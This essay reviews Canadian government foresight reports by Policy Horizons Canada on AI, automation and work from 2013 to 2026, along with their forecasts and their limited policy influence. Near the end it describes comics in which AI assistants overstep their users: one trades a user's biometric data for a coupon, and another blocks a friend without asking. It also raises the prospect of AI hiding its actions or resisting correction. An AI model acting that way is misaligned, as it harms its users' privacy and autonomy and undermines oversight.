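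In early April 2014, the unit released a larger chart summarising the maps, according to *These Beautiful Charts Show The Coming Technologies That Will Change The World* (Business Insider, 2014). Business Insider then printed the dates for each field in articles including *14 Emerging Digital Technologies That Will Change The World* (2014) and *15 Emerging Neurotechnologies That Will Change The World*.

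The dates refer to three stages with unusual definitions. A technology is "scientifically viable" when organisations such as Google, governments and universities are developing it. It is "mainstream" when start-ups and venture capitalists invest in it widely, and "financially viable" when it is generally available on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so a technology that these maps call mainstream may have few users.

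| Technology | Scientifically viable | Mainstream | Financially viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive software agents | Already | 2016 | 2017 |
| Emotion tracking | Already | 2018 | 2019 |
| Botsourcing | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Neural-network image recognition | Already | 2021 | 2022 |
| Brain-to-brain interfaces | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Virtual reality through direct brain stimulation | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |

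Giving a single year for each technology makes the estimates look more precise than they were. On the original map, Policy Horizons Canada's *Digital and Communication Technologies*, Zappa marked a best estimate and a range of possible dates around it, so a miss of a year or two means little.

Proactive software agents are programs that predict what a user will need and act on it, for example by scheduling meetings or sorting email. MetaScan 3's date of 2016 for these agents was reasonable, since Google had released an assistant of this kind for phones in 2012, and by 2016 investors were funding start-ups that sold automatic meeting schedulers.

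The estimated date for image recognition was much too late. In 2012, a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students had won the field's leading international contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their company the next year. An interview with Hinton might have corrected the date. MetaScan 3 lists Google's image search and Facebook's face recognition among the AI tools already in wide use, and the map's references include a January 2013 article about a start-up that planned to use image recognition to sell products to Pinterest users.

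"Botsourcing" means giving autonomous software agents tasks that people have traditionally done, online or in the physical world. 2020 was a fair estimate by the map's definition, because investors were by then putting large sums into software that automated clerical work. More general agents took longer. In late 2026, AI agents can use other programs, search the web and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is close to what Zappa described for online work, but much less so for physical work.

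The estimates were also in the wrong order. Zappa's maps show software agents taking over human tasks a year before image recognition attracts wide investment, but computers became good at recognising images years before they could do varied office work. The estimates for brain technology were far too optimistic. Neither brain-to-brain interfaces nor virtual reality through direct brain stimulation is an ordinary commercial product in late 2026.

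### AI that acts against its operators' intentions

The AI harms that MetaScan 3 describes come mostly from how people use the technology. Firms replace workers, criminals get cheap weapons, and governments and companies watch everyone. The main exception is car accidents, which the report treats as a question of who should pay. It does not consider AI systems that pursue goals their operators never intended, or that resist correction.

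MetaScan 3 came closest to the problem of controlling autonomous machines in its discussion of security. It expected small armed drones to become cheaper and more common, and some to operate autonomously. It said that technology created to improve security "may become the threat". But it asked policy makers how to prepare for the spread of cheap, lethal weapons, and did not ask how to make sure that an autonomous weapon would obey the people who launched it.

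MetaScan 3's reference list includes a draft of "The ethics of artificial intelligence" by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a book chapter that deals partly with how to make AI behave safely in situations its designers did not foresee. The study does not discuss this problem, which is not surprising for a government report, since few researchers worked on it in 2013.

But the problem follows from the team's own expectation that AI would acquire general knowledge and use it in new situations. Engineers can test a postal code reader on most of the kinds of envelopes it is likely to process, but they cannot test a system that thoroughly if it may be given almost any task. They need some other reason to trust that it will do what its operators want.

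## Reception in Ottawa and the unit's later work on AI

Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, published an enthusiastic article about MetaScan 3 soon after the study came out. The writer compared the new technologies to the internet in 1995, when few Canadians used it, and argued that policy makers should prepare for the coming changes as they would for a natural disaster. The writer said readers should "at a minimum" open the report and follow its links to videos and other material.

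The article makes the study sound more certain than it was. Policy Horizons expected AI to take over the routine part of many jobs, but the magazine's writer expected AI and robots to replace all routine work, physical and mental. The article gives the study's horizon as 25 years instead of 10 to 15. It also quotes a warning about "severe consequences for workers" that does not appear in the web edition of MetaScan 3.

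The writer added that competition from virtual workers made the Foreign Worker Program, which lets employers bring people to Canada temporarily, "a minor policy issue". MetaScan 2 had suggested only that immigration might matter less. Later events weakened the writer's claim, because few of the jobs that Canadian employers struggled to fill could be done from abroad.

### Circulation, citation and effect

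There is good evidence that MetaScan 3 circulated, though this does not show that officials cited it or that it affected their decisions. Business Insider reprinted the dates from its technology maps, and Envisioning, the firm that made the maps, says it presented the research to federal policy makers. The Inter-American Dialogue, a think tank in Washington, lists the study in its online library of foresight studies. James Gilbert, who headed Policy Horizons Canada in 2017, told Policy Options that the unit's studies went to the government's senior policy committees and to other countries.

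Evidence that the reports were cited is much weaker. In May 2015, about a year after the release of MetaScan 3, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology began a study of disruptive technologies. *Evidence* (2015), the transcript of its meetings, shows which sources federal officials used. Gerard Peets of Industry Canada opened with a selection of technologies from McKinsey, the World Economic Forum, MIT and Gartner. He suggested that the members ask how disruptive technologies would affect jobs, a question at the centre of MetaScan 3, but his presentation did not mention the report.

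One member, Peggy Nash, said people had written to her about AI, and she asked where it fitted in. Peets called it a platform for making new products, including "products that can think". His colleague Krista Campbell described software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and can help train pilots. Neither answer dealt with unemployment or income support. Two days later, three federal research agencies made opening statements to the same committee. None of the statements mentioned Policy Horizons, though one witness referred again to the lists from McKinsey, the World Economic Forum and MIT.

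No parliamentary committee or department is known to have cited MetaScan 3, and officials are not known to have attributed any decision to it. The study may still have had influence, since deputy ministers oversaw the unit and governments seldom publish what deputy ministers read or discuss. But the 2015 hearings were an obvious occasion to use it, and the officials who briefed the committee drew on foreign consultancies and universities instead.

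### Why foresight may have had little influence

Sustainable Governance Indicators ranks Canada seventh for "sensemaking" overall but says the country has little strategic foresight. It attributes this to electoral cycles, which encourage governments to favour short-term results. Federal budgets typically cover the next five years, while a MetaScan covered the next 10 to 15. Neither the Prime Minister's Office nor the Privy Council Office has an official unit for medium- and long-term scenarios. The government abolished two advisory bodies, the Science Council and the Economic Council, in the early 1990s.

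The assessment cites *Canada's emerging foresight landscape* (Wilner and Roy, 2020), a study of Policy Horizons and newer foresight groups at Global Affairs Canada, the Standards Council of Canada and the Canadian Forest Service. Wilner and Roy found that the newer groups faced structural, institutional and organisational obstacles, including the difficulty of measuring outcomes instead of output. A unit can easily count its reports and workshops, but it is much harder to show that a department wrote a better policy because of them.

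These explanations are plausible but incomplete. Every democracy has elections, so electoral cycles alone can't explain why one foresight unit has less influence than another. The form of the MetaScans probably mattered too. An official deciding whether to change employment insurance needs to know roughly how many people will lose their jobs, when, and what each option would cost. MetaScan 3 offered questions and scenarios without probabilities. These may broaden the official's thinking, but they are hard to use in a budget proposal.

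Gilbert told Policy Options in 2017 that the unit was trying to introduce a new mindset in the public service, so that officials would consider a range of futures 15 to 20 years ahead when making decisions. On this view, foresight work mainly benefits the people who take part in it, and the report is partly a by-product.

The magazine's editor, Jennifer Ditchburn, saw this at a weekly meeting called Scan Club, which public servants from other departments also attended. Each participant had sent in a description of a weak signal, and the group tried to work out where each one might lead. One signal was that Shell was probably buying charging stations for electric cars. Charging takes longer than filling a tank, so participants thought drivers might start shopping while they waited. They also asked whether charging stations would be needed at all if roads could charge cars.

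The unit also took part in Canada Beyond 150, a ten-month programme that began in June 2017 and taught foresight and design methods to public servants from across the country. That year, Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC) and Policy Horizons held workshops on the future of work, according to ESDC's *Changing Nature of Work* (2017). ESDC's human resources staff later worked with the unit for ten months on a study of their own workforce, according to the department's *Foresight*.

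Officials in the department responsible for employment insurance therefore discussed the unit's ideas, but it is unknown whether this changed their later decisions. The claim that foresight changes how people think is hard to refute, because such a change may leave no written trace. The government could have tested it by comparing the later work of people who completed Canada Beyond 150 with that of similar officials who did not take part. The unit's reach was limited. Ditchburn wrote that many of her friends in the public service had never heard of it, and that others thought the previous government had closed it.

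### The 2016 warning about virtual work

In 2016, the unit returned to the main subject of MetaScan 2 with *The Changing Nature of Work*, a short scan covering virtual workers, AI, the global online labour market and the spread of flexible but insecure jobs. The scan repeated the 2012 argument that foreign competition could lower Canadian incomes, and warned that many self-employed people would lack employment insurance and full pension coverage.

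The scan had more figures than MetaScan 2. By 2013, 48 million workers had registered on more than 145 online work platforms, and one leading platform had over 240,000 users in Canada. But people can register without finding work. The boldest projection, of more than a billion users within ten years, came from the staff of Freelancer.com, who had a commercial interest in the platform's growth.

The 2016 scan also improved on the reasoning of MetaScan 2, which had treated virtual work and automation as separate pressures. The new scan put them on a single path, which it called unbundling. The path starts with a career, followed by a full-time job, part-time work, a contract, a project worth $200 on average, a task worth about $5 and a "microtask" worth five cents. The last two stages are tasks shared between people and AI, and full automation. The order makes sense because an employer who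 has divided a job into small, clearly described tasks can more easily send them to a stranger abroad or give them to a machine.

For AI, the scan relied on estimates that 47% of jobs in the United States, 35% in the United Kingdom and 54% in the European Union were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Such estimates measure how many jobs machines could technically do, not how many people will be out of work. The unit acknowledged that experts disagreed about job losses and that many expected new jobs to replace the old ones.

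This time the press paid attention. In July 2016, CBC News' *As 'virtual work' grows, social programs may need a revamp, report argues* (2016) led with the threat to wages, employment insurance, the minimum wage and maternity leave. It quoted the unit's statement that online work "could make self-employment the dominant form of work in Canada". The quotation is not in the short scan and probably comes from a 13-page companion, Policy Horizons Canada's *Canada and the changing nature of work* (2016).

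BCBusiness changed "could" to "will" in its headline, *Virtual work will lower incomes and threaten social security*, much as Canadian Government Executive had done with MetaScan 3. BCBusiness also reported that the unit expected most Canadians to earn some of their income from virtual work by 2030. That is still possible in principle, because official statistics can miss small online jobs, but self-employment has not become the dominant form of work.

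In June 2019, Policy Horizons Canada published two more studies of the same subjects. *The Next Digital Economy* covered the economy as a whole, and *The Future of Work* built on it. The unit based both on interviews and workshops with several departments and outside experts, and in both it asked readers to consider whether their organisations were prepared for significant disruption.

### What changed in the 2025 report on AI

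Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) was the first report from a new AI project involving several departments. It has ten "insights", each describing the present, possible futures and their implications. They cover the internet, security, trust, bias, predictions of human behaviour, small AI models, smart devices, privacy, children's data and personal relationships.

The 2025 report repeats several ideas from MetaScan 3 with newer examples. MetaScan 3 predicted the end of public anonymity, and the 2025 report points out that owners of old security cameras can connect them to facial recognition software. MetaScan 3 also raised concerns about cheap armed drones, and the 2025 report describes swarms of them overwhelming air defences. The newer report again discusses the difficulty of classifying new products, using smart watches as the example instead of a brain-stimulation device.

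The report's biggest omission is work, since none of its ten insights is about employment, wages or income support, which had been central to the unit's studies since 2012. The report mentions jobs only in passing, for example when it suggests that businesses may no longer need web designers. This is surprising because ChatGPT had been available for more than two years, and its ability to write text and code had made AI's effect on professional jobs a more pressing question.

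Much of the new material concerns AI that works badly. A section on bias describes an audit of two hiring tools, which found that an applicant's predicted personality could change if the CV was submitted as plain text instead of a Word file. A section on trust cites polls in which 30% of Canadians used AI, up from 25% a year earlier, and 63% were nervous about products that contained it. MetaScan 3 had focused more on what would happen if the technology succeeded.

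The 2025 report also casts doubt on one of MetaScan 3's proposals. In 2013 the unit suggested using AI to customise income support and to help officials identify "freeloaders". The Dutch tax authority later used a self-learning system to predict fraud in childcare benefits. According to Policy Horizons Canada, the system wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts. Some lost their homes, more than 3,000 children were taken into care, and the government resigned in 2021. The unit concluded that predictions about individuals might never become accurate enough for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

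The section on small models has the clearest lesson for regulators. Phi-3, a model from early 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), performed about as well as GPT-3.5, a 2022 model with 175 billion. If a phone or laptop can run a capable model, rules that apply only to the largest models will miss many of the systems people use, and regulators may not know who is running them.

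Parts of the report were out of date when it appeared. It describes GPT-4 Turbo, released in late 2023, as the model currently considered the most powerful, although OpenAI had released stronger ones by February 2025. It also presents 75 billion connected devices "by 2025" as a future possibility. MetaScan 3 had also come out several months after its research ended, but a similar delay matters more in AI, where the leading models change several times a year.

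### The 2026 scenarios

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents 20 insights through four scenarios, illustrated with comics, short stories and invented documents, some dated 2035. In the first scenario, AI is built into almost every public and private space. In the second, people rely on AI agents for advice, friendship and love. In the third, institutions use unreliable AI to make decisions that nobody can easily challenge. The fourth returns to the subject of employment.

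In the employment scenario, AI does not fully automate most jobs, but AI and robots undercut wages and make work harder to find. Firms can grow without hiring, similar to the jobless growth described in MetaScan 3. Progress is uneven, and some employers dismiss workers, discover that the new system doesn't work and try to hire them back. In one comic, a former employee declines the offer because AI has made her own business idea affordable.

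The scenario reverses an expectation from 2013, when MetaScan 3 described a future in which AI would handle routine cases and people would deal with the unusual ones, so the remaining work would require more skill. In the 2026 version, AI takes over much of the creative and stimulating work, and people check its output. One character with a graduate degree is still reviewing cases near midnight because customers have complained about the AI's mistakes.

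This also weakens the earlier claim that technology would greatly increase output with fewer workers. Suppose an AI system prepares a case in one minute and a person needs ten minutes to check it. The person can approve 48 cases in an eight-hour day, and a faster AI would not raise that number. Policy Horizons Canada therefore warned that AI might not solve Canada's productivity problems. This limit would disappear if the AI became reliable enough for people to check only a small sample, but the scenario does not explore that possibility.

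MetaScan 3 left out the problem of AI acting against its user's intentions, but two of the comics come close to it. In one, a father asks his AI assistant to order pizza and find a coupon, and the assistant trades his biometric data for the coupon. In the other, a phone overhears a girl complaining about a friend and blocks the friend without asking. The mistakes are small and the owners soon discover them. Neither comic covers what would happen if a more capable system hid its actions or resisted correction.

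The range of futures is still narrow. AI is widespread in all four of the 2026 scenarios, as digital technology was in MetaScan 2, though the new set includes the possibility that AI fails. None of the four describes AI that can do nearly all work better than people, which several leading companies are trying to build. Competition from virtual workers abroad, the unit's main warning in 2012 and 2016, no longer appears in the scenarios.

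### The unit's position in 2026

Policy Horizons Canada now lists AI first among its four areas of work, ahead of economic, social and governance futures. The unit reports to the employment department's minister through its deputy minister. According to Policy Horizons Canada, its steering committee includes the deputy ministers of finance, health and industry, the head of the Communications Security Establishment (Canada's electronic intelligence agency) and three members from universities and a think tank. This gives the unit access to senior officials, but it is outside the departments that serve the prime minister and set the budget.

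Policy Horizons' influence on AI policy is still hard to see. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, acknowledges more than 11,000 public submissions and advice from a 28-member task force. Policy Horizons may still have contributed, as its steering committee includes the industry department's deputy minister. Outside government, Amell's *AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Open Scholarship* discusses the 2025 report's relevance to academic research.

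Other recent studies have attracted more political attention. After the unit published a report on possible disruptions in May 2024, a member of Parliament asked in writing which outsiders had contributed and whether the government had paid them, according to openparliament.ca. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, wrote that another report had "predicted" a 2040 in which poor Canadians hunt and forage for food. The unit had called that future plausible, but not desired or preferred.

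The Western Standard, citing the news service Blacklock's Reporter, put the unit's annual budget at $3.8 million after a 6% increase. The Communications Security Establishment transferred $150,000 of this money, and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, which funds university research, transferred $65,000. Together these transfers about equal the increase, and they suggest that some federal bodies find the work useful enough to pay for. The research council had already used the unit in 2018 to identify global challenges that its own programme might study.

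Employment and Social Development Canada, the unit's parent department, plans to cut annual spending by $780.5 million by 2028–29 and eliminate about 1,500 full-time positions over three years, partly by using more technology. It is unclear whether any of those positions are at Policy Horizons.
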